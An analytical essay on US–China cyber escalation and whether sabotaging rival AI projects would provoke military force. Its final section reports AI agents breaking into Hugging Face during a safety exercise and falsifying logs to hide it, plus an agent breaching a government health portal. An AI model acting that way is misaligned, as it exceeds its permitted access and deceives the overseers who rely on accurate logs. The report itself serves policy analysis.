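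A bigger practical problem may be that the target will struggle to tell whether an attack is reversible, because encrypted files look much like wiped ones in the first hours. A reversible attack can calm a crisis only if the target knows it is reversible. To reassure the target, the attacker would have to admit responsibility, which would remove the deniability that made the attack seem safe.

### Four mechanisms for calm and escalation

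Healey and Jervis accept that cyber conflict has not led to war and ask when that might change. They distinguish systems that counteract disturbances from systems in which each disturbance causes a larger one. They use four mechanisms to describe when cyber conflict behaves in each way.

The calming mechanism is called Pressure Release. Hacking gives leaders a nonlethal way to act, which can limit escalation in times of relative peace or when everyone involved strongly wants to limit the conflict. This mechanism has more support than any other. The evidence is the lack of military replies to hacking and the behaviour of the United States and Iran. In September 2020, the *New York Times* reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large direct retaliation against the United States while allowing cyber operations to continue. Pressure Release could also work in a Taiwan crisis if the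 American and Chinese governments were both determined to avoid a war.

In the Spark mechanism, hacking itself causes the crisis. This requires cyber conflict to keep intensifying while governments misjudge how their own operations look to others. In Healey and Jervis's example, American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin believed the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of embarrassing financial records, were an American operation. That belief was part of his reason for interfering in that year's US election, which led to Cyber Command's 2018 operation against a Russian propaganda company. Each step followed from a grievance about the one before, but none caused a military crisis. The example is therefore good evidence that misperception intensifies cyber conflict, but weak evidence that it leads to force.

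"Pull Out the Big Guns" begins with a crisis that cyber operations didn't cause, such as one that follows a collision between warships. If the participants aren't strongly committed to limiting the conflict, they take more risks with their cyber weapons, and their victims feel freer to respond with force. Healey and Jack Snyder, a political scientist, suggest that hackers may have been restrained since 1991 only because great powers were avoiding armed attacks of every kind.

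Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best test so far, and it offers only partial support. Russia launched many more cyber operations around the start of the war, but their average severity fell. Russia also had missiles and was fighting a weaker country, so it had less need for drastic cyber attacks than China or the United States might have against each other.

Junior commanders could take risks that their leaders would not. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy followed its standard procedure and dropped depth charges to harass Soviet submarines, some of which carried nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis expect cyber units in the next such crisis to have even more freedom to act.

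The last mechanism, the Escalation Inversion, begins when war looks likely and each side believes that attacking first in cyberspace brings an advantage. A government might expect to lose its access to an enemy network within weeks, and might also think a cyber attack is mild enough to risk. The features that make hacking a safe outlet in peacetime then tempt leaders to attack early. Healey compares this to the 1950s, when the United States based nuclear bombers close to the Soviet Union. The bombers were threatening and easy to destroy on the ground, which gave Moscow a reason to strike them first.

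The evidence for the inversion is mostly about beliefs. James Miller, once the Pentagon's third-ranking official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". The Pentagon has reported that Chinese military writings recommend attacking an enemy's command and logistics networks early in a conflict. Healey and Jervis reinterpret Kreps and Schneider's finding that Americans are less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical one. If the United States would tolerate a surprise cyber attack, they argue, an enemy might as well try one.

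Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubts that such an attack would achieve much, because hackers can't hold territory and a victim could respond with its armed forces while repairing its systems. This is a good argument against starting a war with a cyber attack alone, but it is weaker when missiles are planned to follow, as they were when Cyber Command helped open the American attack on Iran in 2026.

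The Naval War College games are better evidence against the inversion, since American officials usually launched cyber attacks only after conventional ones. If those officials were typical, American leaders would be reluctant to hack first. But the games are weak evidence about Chinese leaders, and they may no longer reflect how American leaders would act.

### From a discovered intrusion to the use of force

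In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham traced one route to war that starts with the preparatory intrusions each side makes in peacetime. Once a crisis begins, both sides expect attacks and search their own systems harder, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been there for months.

The victim then has to guess what the intruder wants. A recent or badly hidden break-in is some evidence that the intruder plans to use it soon, but not proof. The intruder can't easily reassure the victim. It would lose its access if it admitted which networks it had entered, and a promise only to spy would not be credible, because the same access allows an attack.

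Chinese hacking of Taiwan shows how hard it is to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the AI agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Lee, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls China's hacking of Taiwan industrial-scale espionage, and there are no reports that the agents disrupted anything. But a government that expected an invasion might reasonably have seen the same intrusions as preparation to cause a blackout.

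Buchanan and Cunningham describe four reasons why a government might respond to such a discovery with force:

- It fears that its weapons or communications will fail if it waits, so it acts while they still work.
- The crisis has already convinced it that the rival is hostile, so it assumes the worst about the intrusion and may expect missiles to follow.
- Its leaders are surprised and angry, and anger makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks. Fear tends to make them more cautious.
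- Senior officials are alarmed by something that specialists consider routine, and the specialists aren't in the room.

None of this makes force inevitable. Buchanan and Cunningham, who count some cyber attacks as force, describe four possible outcomes. Which one occurs depends on how serious the threat seems and what other reasons leaders have to fight.

| Outcome | How leaders see the intrusion | Other reasons to fight or hold back | Do they use force? |
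|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | The threat alone is enough | Yes |
| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | They see political or military gains from fighting | Yes |
| Bluster | Not a serious threat | None needed | No |
| Countervailing incentives | A serious threat | The reasons to avoid war are stronger | No |

High political stakes make deliberate escalation more likely, while military weakness encourages restraint. Buchanan and Cunningham think that in the 2010s, China would have had strong reasons to tolerate even an alarming American intrusion, because it would probably have lost a war. They warn that those reasons may not last as the military balance evens out. If they are right, China's past restraint may be due more to US military strength than to anything about hacking itself.

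### What American officials understood

American officials learned early how easily they could misread an intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into the US military's logistics and communications networks. General John Campbell, who ran information operations for the Joint Staff, worried that the hackers could disrupt a deployment. Investigators traced the intrusion, known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

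Obama's 2012 directive took account of this danger by requiring the president to approve any cyber operation, whether spying or attack, that was "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences", including serious retaliation against the United States. After Donald Trump loosened the rules in 2018, General Nakasone and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote that Cyber Command took the risk of escalation seriously and was confident it could manage that risk.

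Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that Washington understood the risk but believed it had the risk under control. That belief came from years of hacking outside a crisis. Even if it is correct, rivals may have held back because they feared the US military rather than because they didn't mind the intrusions.

### How Chinese writers and officials see the risk

Chinese military writers know that spying and attack are hard to tell apart. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book by the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, says the two work in essentially the same way and an operator can switch between them by pressing a key. In 2016 Xi Jinping, China's leader, warned that a security weakness could lie hidden for years and be activated at any time.

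But most of the Chinese writers whom Buchanan and Cunningham examined did not warn that a rival might mistake Chinese spying for the start of an attack. The 2013 book says that every country spies through computer networks and that the chance of this causing a crisis or a war is "not high". In 2016 an unnamed expert at the same academy warned that operations whose effects were too strong or too weak could cause escalation, but also recommended planting hidden access in rival networks during peacetime as a deterrent. A rival that found this access during a crisis would have good reason to fear an attack.

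Chinese academics disagree with each other much as Western ones do. Liu Yangyue, of the army's National University of Defense Technology, used the same kind of incident data as Western optimists and found that states don't automatically assume the worst when hacked. He worried more about coincidences such as Solar Sunrise, when a third party's intrusion came to light during preparations for a military operation. Li Bin and Zhao Tong, two Chinese arms control specialists, reported that some Chinese experts think fears about cyber weapons in a crisis are based on logic rather than evidence.

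Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel, was more pessimistic. She and Ariel Levite wrote in *China Military Science* that cyberspace would be one of the earliest and most destabilizing places for a US–China conflict to break out, because both sides would see military value in using their cyber weapons early. This argument is close to the Escalation Inversion. They also warned, without going into detail, that one side might mistake the other's spying on its networks for an attack or preparation for one.

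Chinese military writers say little about misread spying. They may have considered the problem and decided it was minor, or they may not have thought about it much. Buchanan and Cunningham think the second is more likely, but their sources were old and few, and secrecy could also explain the gap.

In her later book on Chinese strategy, *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Cunningham argues that China developed cyber attacks, conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons as substitutes for nuclear threats, to give it leverage in a limited war against a stronger opponent. A government with that strategy might deliberately use a cyber attack in a Taiwan crisis to frighten its opponent with the threat of escalation.

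Chinese officials have also become more willing to accuse the United States in public. In 2020, Buchanan and Cunningham wrote that China had never officially blamed another state for a cyber attack. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. A foreign ministry spokesman called the alleged hack a case of planting the means for "potential large-scale destructive operations", according to an article in the state-run *Global Times* (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*).

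Chinese officials now publicly describe an American intrusion as preparation for an attack, the interpretation that Buchanan and Cunningham feared. The accusation was convenient, since the spokesman repeated it a day after Washington accused China of hacking, and it may not reflect what Chinese leaders privately believe. Either way, they responded with an announcement rather than force.

### Weak safeguards

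Better communication could stop a misreading from turning into a war, but Buchanan and Cunningham found that the two militaries had no official dialogue about cyber operations. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officials on American cyber strategy. The Chinese gave no briefing in return, and the effort collapsed that year when the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Healey and Jervis wrote in 2020 that China's leaders were still angry about the charges and had banned military-to-military contacts.

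The United States and China also had poor channels for communicating in a crisis. They had a hotline for cybercrime and a general defence hotline set up in 2008, whereas the United States and Russia had three channels for cyber incidents, including a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. In a crisis, generalists would therefore have to discuss a technical problem that many of them didn't understand.

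A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The United States and China may not agree on where war begins. US Cyber Command sees a fairly clear threshold between everyday hacking and armed conflict. A 2017 Chinese textbook says that the line between war and peace is fuzzier in cyberspace than elsewhere, and that hacking intensifies as war approaches and can merge into the war. Hacking that American officers consider routine might look to Chinese officers like the opening stage of a war.

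China has tightened control over its military hackers, which could reduce the risk. From 2015 it brought them together in one organisation, making it easier for top leaders to prevent unauthorised attacks. In 2024 it reorganised them again, as a separate Cyberspace Force. Tighter control makes accidental escalation less likely, but it doesn't help leaders interpret an American intrusion correctly.

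### How each side has answered the other's hacking

The best available baseline is how Washington and Beijing have responded when they found, or said they had found, each other's hackers. The table sorts the main public responses, counting sanctions as legal measures and court-approved action against hackers' equipment as "cyber".

| Date | What the responding side objected to | Response | Kind |
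|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chinese theft of American companies' secrets | United States charged five army officers | Legal |
| 2015 | Theft of US government personnel files | United States reportedly decided to retaliate, threatened sanctions and then negotiated an agreement | Diplomatic; any secret response is unknown |
| January 2024 | Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure | United States removed malware from routers that the hackers used | Legal and cyber |
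| March 2024 | Spying on critics of China, businesses and politicians | United States charged seven hackers and imposed sanctions on two | Legal |
| September 2024 | A network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices | United States disabled it | Legal and cyber |
| January 2025 | PlugX malware | United States deleted it from over 4,200 American computers | Legal and cyber |
| March 2025 | Hacking for hire for the Chinese government | United States charged 12 contractors and police officers | Legal |
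| April 2025 | Attacks on the Asian Winter Games | Chinese police put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list | Legal |
| October 2025 | Hacking of the National Time Service Center | China accused the NSA in public | Diplomatic |
| August 2026 | Hacking of American agencies | United States seized two platforms' domains | Legal and cyber |
| October 2026 | Attempts to enter critical infrastructure | United States began seizing seven more domains | Legal |

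The 2015 case came closest to a bargain. Chinese hackers had stolen millions of files on federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, called this "honorable espionage work" against a legitimate target, but the Obama administration decided to retaliate. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. They didn't promise to stop spying on each other's governments or preparing attacks, and by 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

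Since then, Washington has relied mainly on the courts. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in March 2024 (*Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*) and again a year later (*Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*), although China was never likely to hand over the defendants.

Other cases combined a court order with technical action. The department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reported that the hackers tried and failed to stop the September 2024 operation. *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reported that the PlugX operation took months and involved foreign partners.

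Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, is the most relevant case for a Taiwan crisis. In February 2024, American agencies said it had entered energy, water, transport and communications networks, including some in Guam, so that it could disrupt them in a major crisis or conflict. The US government saw this as preparation for an attack, not just spying, and responded with public warnings and court orders. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, at a meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

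In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). QScan found and infected vulnerable devices, and QTRouter hid where attacks came from. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reported that the department traced both platforms to a private company in Nanjing, and that their main users were the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Their alleged targets since 2018 included the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. American officials said the seizures left both platforms inoperable, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

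China denied the hacking charge and criticised the United States, and its foreign ministry called for dialogue between equals, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double Standards*. China had made similar denials that July (Global Times, *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes*, 2026) and did so again in October over the seven domains (Global Times, *China rebuts US allegations of China-linked hacking activities*).

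Both sides' responses probably haven't changed much. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) expects Beijing to keep building networks of hijacked devices because they are so useful.

None of the known responses was military, even to Volt Typhoon and the alleged attack on the time service, which the targeted governments described as preparation for destructive attacks. Restraint in those two cases is stronger evidence against escalation than restraint over ordinary spying. But both sides had time to decide how to respond, neither expected a war that month, and the table would not include any secret cyber responses.

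The closest this period came to a Taiwan crisis was in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island. China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and cancelled several military talks with the United States. Hackers took Taiwanese government websites offline and put insults to Pelosi on screens in shops and a railway station. Taiwan restored its systems and didn't respond with force. The episode shows that a tense moment doesn't make every cyber incident dangerous. But the hacking was little more than vandalism, so we can't infer from it how a government would react to losing something it needed in a war.

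### Would leaders close to war ignore an intrusion?

Optimists can reply that a crisis gives leaders a strong reason to ignore a cyber incident. A government trying to avoid a war between nuclear powers risks far more by overreacting than by tolerating the hacking. It might even welcome the hacking as a sign that its rival would rather not use military force.

A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a war would cost a government C, and that it thinks a war will happen anyway with probability w. It has found an intrusion, and thinks there is a probability r that the intruder is preparing an attack that would add a loss of L in a war. If it strikes now, it pays C for certain. If it waits, it expects to pay w(C + rL). Striking is the better choice when

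w > C / (C + rL).

The table sets C at 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that the intrusion is preparation (r) | Extra loss if it is (L) | How likely war must seem before striking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 95% |
| 50% | 50 | 80% |
| 50% | 200 | 50% |

The optimists are mostly right in the top two rows, where even a government that thinks war is more likely than not should wait. Options the model leaves out, such as expelling the intruder or moving forces out of danger, make waiting even more attractive.

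But the pessimists' mechanisms change these numbers. An intrusion into the systems that control missiles or warships raises L. Specialists might put r at 10% while alarmed ministers put it at 50%. An angry leader may underestimate C. Most importantly, discovering the intrusion may itself raise w, if leaders take it as proof that their rival has already decided to fight. The optimists' argument is therefore strongest while leaders still think they can avoid war, and it weakens as they lose that hope.

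The two sides disagree about whether finding an intrusion makes leaders think war is coming. Records of past crises could help answer this. India and Pakistan's exchange of missile strikes in May 2025 is a candidate because both countries have nuclear weapons. If the optimists are right, the records should show technicians dealing with intrusions while leaders discussed other things. If the pessimists are right, they should show intrusions cited as reasons to raise alert levels or attack sooner.

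Chinese evidence would be especially valuable. Newer military writings could show whether the Cyberspace Force has rules for spying during a crisis, and whether its officers now recognise that a rival might mistake the spying for an attack. Researchers could also run games with retired Chinese officers, in which some teams find an intrusion in their command network and others don't. They would learn most by recording each team's estimate of the chance of war before and after the discovery, since that estimate can change even when nobody uses force.

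## Do the findings hold for sabotage of rival AI projects?

The evidence on what has kept cyber conflict below the level of force comes from attacks on banks, ministries, power grids and one uranium plant. A leading AI project differs from all of these targets in three ways: its owner can keep copies of it, its failure can look like bad luck, and its owner may believe that the country's future depends on it. The first two differences should make restraint after sabotage more likely, and the third should make it less likely. A crisis over Taiwan would also change the likelihood of restraint.

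### Testing each condition

Some sabotage would do limited damage. Developers save copies of a model at intervals as they train it, so an attack that only stopped the training run would set them back days or weeks. Secretly corrupting the data or software would delay them longer, because the saved copies might be corrupt too, and engineers would have to work out when the corruption began.

In a close race, though, even a delay of a few months may be impossible to make up. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts Chinese sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. Sabotage that met this test would erase the whole US lead, which is not a limited effect. A blockade of Taiwan would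 make recovery harder, since neither country could easily replace advanced chips ruined in an attack.

Outside a crisis, sabotage is easy to deny, since the victim can blame an ordinary failure and may not notice an intruder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarised a meeting of about 50 experts, who warned that many leading AI companies still protect themselves more like universities or start-ups and may learn of a break-in late or from outsiders. The victim would also have more than one suspect. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't compete in AI by other means. A Taiwan crisis would remove most of that doubt, even if proof still took weeks.

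The stakes are a problem for sabotage-based deterrence because it assumes that both governments take superintelligence seriously. A government that does so has much to lose if its project is sabotaged, while one that doubts AI will decide its future can tolerate a ruined training run. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, which would make sabotage of a Chinese project less provocative.

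During a blockade, an AI model due next year might matter less to either government than its warships. Models that the armed forces already use would matter more, so an attack on a data centre that handled both kinds of model could be much more provocative than the attacker intended.

The value of keeping access is probably the most reliable reason for restraint in peacetime. An intruder who can wreck a training run can often watch it too, and may be able to copy the model. Delaney suggests that China might choose to follow closely behind the United States, using stolen weights if necessary, and so never need to attack. This reason weakens in a crisis, when both sides hunt for intruders.

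How much time leaders have to reflect depends on how fast AI is improving. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that by most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They were responding to David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days to weeks. If he is right, leaders could have as little time to decide as in a crisis, even without one over Taiwan.

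Rivals have an incentive to respect unwritten rules when they expect to keep competing. Washington and Beijing expect to be rivals for decades, but whoever wins a race to superintelligence might never have to compete again. Sabotage would therefore look most urgent just as that incentive was disappearing.

| Condition | Quiet year | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and temporary effects | Holds for a stopped run; doubtful after months of hidden damage | Weaker, because ruined chips are harder to replace |
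| Deniability | Holds for quiet sabotage; weak for open attacks | Suspicion is immediate, though proof is slow |
| Modest stakes | Holds if the target doubts that AI will decide its future | Weak, especially if the armed forces use the same data centre |
| Value in keeping access | Holds | Weakens as both sides search for intruders |
| Time to reflect | Holds unless a sudden leap in AI seems close | Fails |
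| Expected future rounds | Holds until one side seems about to win for good | Weak if the outcome over Taiwan also looks final |

These judgements rest on theory, since nobody has observed such a case. They suggest that if AI is improving gradually and relations are calm, a government would probably tolerate quiet sabotage of an AI project, much as governments have tolerated other cyber attacks. Either a military crisis or a belief that one side is about to move far ahead in AI could end that tolerance.

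### The dispute over whether threats of sabotage are stabilising

Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, accept that sabotage carries a risk of escalation, but they blame the AI race for it. They think states that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would attack it anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder, inspections and talks about which projects are intolerable would make those attacks more predictable.

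Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND, who object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. This argument may persuade a government considering an attack, but the target decides how to respond, and Washington is unlikely to accept that an American company's training run was an act of war against China.

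Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently see training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may change, but both governments would have to accept the new norms before the first serious attack to avoid misreading it.

The RAND researchers also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold develops this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that superintelligence is near, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A government could also underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American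 officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its American rivals. Either government might also attack first because it feared that the other was about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that their proposal would reduce them through transparency. This answer is only partly convincing. A race without sabotage plans would also produce false alarms, but a government that already has access to its rival's data centres can act on one within hours. The transparency they propose is also a long way off. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

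Another objection is that it may be possible to deter sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which in their reading allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. If China feared such a response more than it feared American superintelligence, it would not sabotage American AI projects, and its threat to do so would be empty.

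Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this directly, but one of their examples supports the objection. They argue that vague threats can deter, noting that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to devastating cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and that nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. But if vague threats protect the grid, they should also protect the power plants that supply data centres, which are among the proposal's targets. Sabotage too mild to trigger those threats would remain possible, which again favours the lower rungs of the ladder.

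Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, the second is that China will then sabotage American AI effectively, and the third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, for a combined probability of about 25%. His figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States does not back down, which could mean that it keeps training models in protected sites or that it goes to war.

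Delaney notes that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem "less outlandish". The fighting would probably also make the United States less willing to back down. If, for illustration, the second probability rises to 80% and the third falls to 30%, the chance that sabotage works as its advocates hope falls from 25% to 17%. The chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down rises from 17% to 39%.

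Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison is awkward for them because Iran's rivals went from sabotage to bombing.

### Why quiet sabotage deters little

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Quiet sabotage works best when the victim blames its own engineers, but then the victim learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Open sabotage makes the threat clear but removes the deniability that has helped victims avoid responding publicly.

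The RAND researchers raise a related problem. Giving up a project costs a state about as much as having the project sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way, so it may as well try. Suppose that building superintelligence first would be worth V to a state, that the attempt costs K, and that the state expects sabotage to stop it with probability m. Trying is worthwhile when

(1 − m)V > K.

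If the prize is worth ten times the cost, sabotage deters the state only if the state expects it to succeed more than 90% of the time. The threshold is higher if the state fears that its rival will win the race.

A saboteur could lower the threshold by threatening a penalty P on top of the loss of the project. Pursuing the project is then worthwhile when (1 − m)V > K + mP. If sabotage has an even chance of working and the prize is still worth ten times the cost, the penalty has to exceed eight times the cost of the project. Degrading a training run can't do that much damage. Attacking many data centres or threatening assets unrelated to AI might, so the need to deter pushes a state towards the acts most likely to start a war.

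Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that deterrence doesn't require anyone to trace a particular attack. A government could announce that it was ready to sabotage dangerous projects and then say nothing about any individual failure. They add that sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone, because it slows the rival and forces it to spend money on protection.

But a government that advertises its readiness becomes a suspect whenever its rival's project fails. Suppose that 20% of training runs fail seriously without sabotage and 80% with it. The table shows how strongly the victim should suspect its rival after a failure.

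| Situation | Belief before the failure that the rival is sabotaging the run | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year, no declared policy | 5% | 17% |
| Quiet year, rival advertises its readiness | 30% | 63% |
| Taiwan crisis | 50% | 80% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an ordinary fault could be mistaken for an attack. A government that had advertised its readiness would have trouble convincing anyone that it was not responsible.

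Hendrycks and Khoja also think a government can use early, mild attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney agrees that governments can communicate limits by escalating gradually. But the rival has to recognise the failure as an attack, know who did it and understand which of its activities provoked it, all of which are harder when the sabotage is quiet. A government could explain its attack privately and still keep deniability in public, but only if the companies involved also kept quiet, and they may have to explain a large loss to investors.

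### A project with copies and many sites

AI projects are harder to stop than Iran's uranium enrichment, which took place at a few plants that its enemies could return to year after year. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can store in several places, so sabotage has to come before training ends. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models and several more in allied countries, so stopping one company would leave the others running.

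The hardware is more vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of chips, produce too much heat to hide underground easily, and depend on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Physical damage would therefore last longer than damage to software, and it would also be harder to pass off as a fault.

The table shows what a delay of 26 weeks, roughly Delaney's threshold, would require, and the chance that at least one attack draws a military response if each has a 1% or 5% chance of doing so.

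| What each attack achieves | Attacks needed | Risk at 1% per attack | Risk at 5% per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 13 weeks and always works | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| Costs two weeks and always works | 13 | 12% | 49% |
| Costs two weeks and works half the time | 26 on average | 23% | 74% |

The figures are again illustrative, and real attacks would not be independent. The risk per attack might fall as the target got used to being attacked, just as governments have got used to spying, or rise if the target decided that its rival meant to stop it for good. Each attack would also show defenders how the intruders got in, making the next one harder.

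AI tools could change these numbers, but probably not in one direction. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds that AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others.

Sabotage with lasting effects therefore tends to be risky, because it has to be either repeated or physically destructive. Slowly corrupting a training run is a partial exception, because a single operation could waste months and leave few traces. This probably makes it the most useful kind of sabotage for a state that only wants to delay its rival, but leaving few traces also makes it the weakest deterrent.

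### The same attack in four settings

Suppose that intruders tamper with the cooling system of a large data centre. They also tamper with the software that takes faulty chips out of service, a method that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Some chips overheat and the training run stops. The last clean copy of the model is three weeks old and repairs take two weeks, so the developer loses five weeks. Nobody is hurt, and no government claims responsibility.

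If China sabotaged an American AI company when there was no crisis over Taiwan, the company would at first know only that its equipment had failed. It would probably call its engineers before contacting the government. Weeks later, investigators might find the planted code and suspect China, Russia, a disgruntled employee or an AI agent. The White House would come under pressure to name the culprit, and would probably respond with criminal charges, sanctions or a secret operation. Beijing would not know whether anyone had noticed the sabotage, and a slow American reaction might tempt it to try again.

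In the second week of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the same company would report the failure within hours. American officials would immediately suspect Beijing and wonder whether the ports and military networks would be attacked next. They could not count on replacement chips from Taiwan. Allies and Congress would be watching for weakness, and if the company or its staff talked to the press, the president would have to respond in public.

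Yet the attack would leave American forces near Taiwan intact, and bombing the Chinese mainland over a data centre would risk nuclear war, so a retaliatory cyber attack or a higher alert level seems more likely than a strike. The greater danger is that the sabotage would convince US leaders that China had decided to fight, which would make every later incident harder to ignore.

Beijing might intend the five lost weeks only as a warning to stay out of the blockade, and a gentler one than sinking a ship. But if it stayed silent to preserve deniability, the Americans would have to guess whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war.

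If sabotage caused a Chinese AI project to fail outside a crisis, Beijing might learn of the failure sooner than Washington would if the target were American, because leading Chinese AI firms, as Arnold notes, have close ties to the state, which can require their help. Beijing could also keep the failure out of the news. It would have fewer suspects, since few countries besides the United States have both the skill and the motive.

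The same damage would also hurt China more. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China opposed the move, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that it would test the two countries' fragile détente. Chinese leaders could see the destruction of their chips as the next step in an American campaign to hold their country back.

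Beijing would probably make a public accusation, do some hacking of its own and put more money into the project, much as Iran did in response to sabotage. Its leaders would have little reason to use force over a loss they could conceal. Washington would know it had set a rival back by five weeks, but it might also have lost its best source of intelligence on that rival's progress.

In the second week of a blockade, Chinese leaders would already expect American intervention. Because Cyber Command took part in the attack on Iran, they could interpret a sudden failure at a major data centre as preparation for air strikes, particularly if the Chinese army used the same site. Chinese commanders might want to use their access to American infrastructure before the Americans found and closed it. Their reply would also be a cyber operation, but it could be much more destructive than the original sabotage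 if it hit power or transport networks.

If a Chinese AI project were sabotaged, Beijing could use its control of the press to keep the attack secret, which would let it do nothing without looking weak. Washington would have more trouble hiding an attack on a private company, so it would face more public pressure to respond. But Beijing would be more likely to mistake sabotage for the start of a war, because it would have more reason than Washington to expect missile strikes on its mainland to follow.

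In all four settings, the sabotage alone seems unlikely to provoke a military strike. In the two crisis settings, it could still change what leaders believe about the other side's plans. A government might tolerate losing five weeks of training but strike because it took the sabotage as a sign that a larger attack was coming.

### AI agents that break in without orders

Some intrusions may have no government behind them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relayed a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

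A guilty government could conveniently blame a runaway AI agent, but the excuse could also encourage restraint, because a victim that wanted to avoid a confrontation could accept it despite private doubts.

Even when the excuse is true, the facts may take time to emerge. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the target had been a Chinese AI laboratory, Washington could have spent a week sincerely but wrongly denying any American involvement. Beijing, after finding American code and falsified logs in its systems, would have had good reason to think that Washington was lying. In a quiet year, that delay might cause an angry exchange of statements, but in the second week of a blockade, the correction could come too late to prevent escalation.

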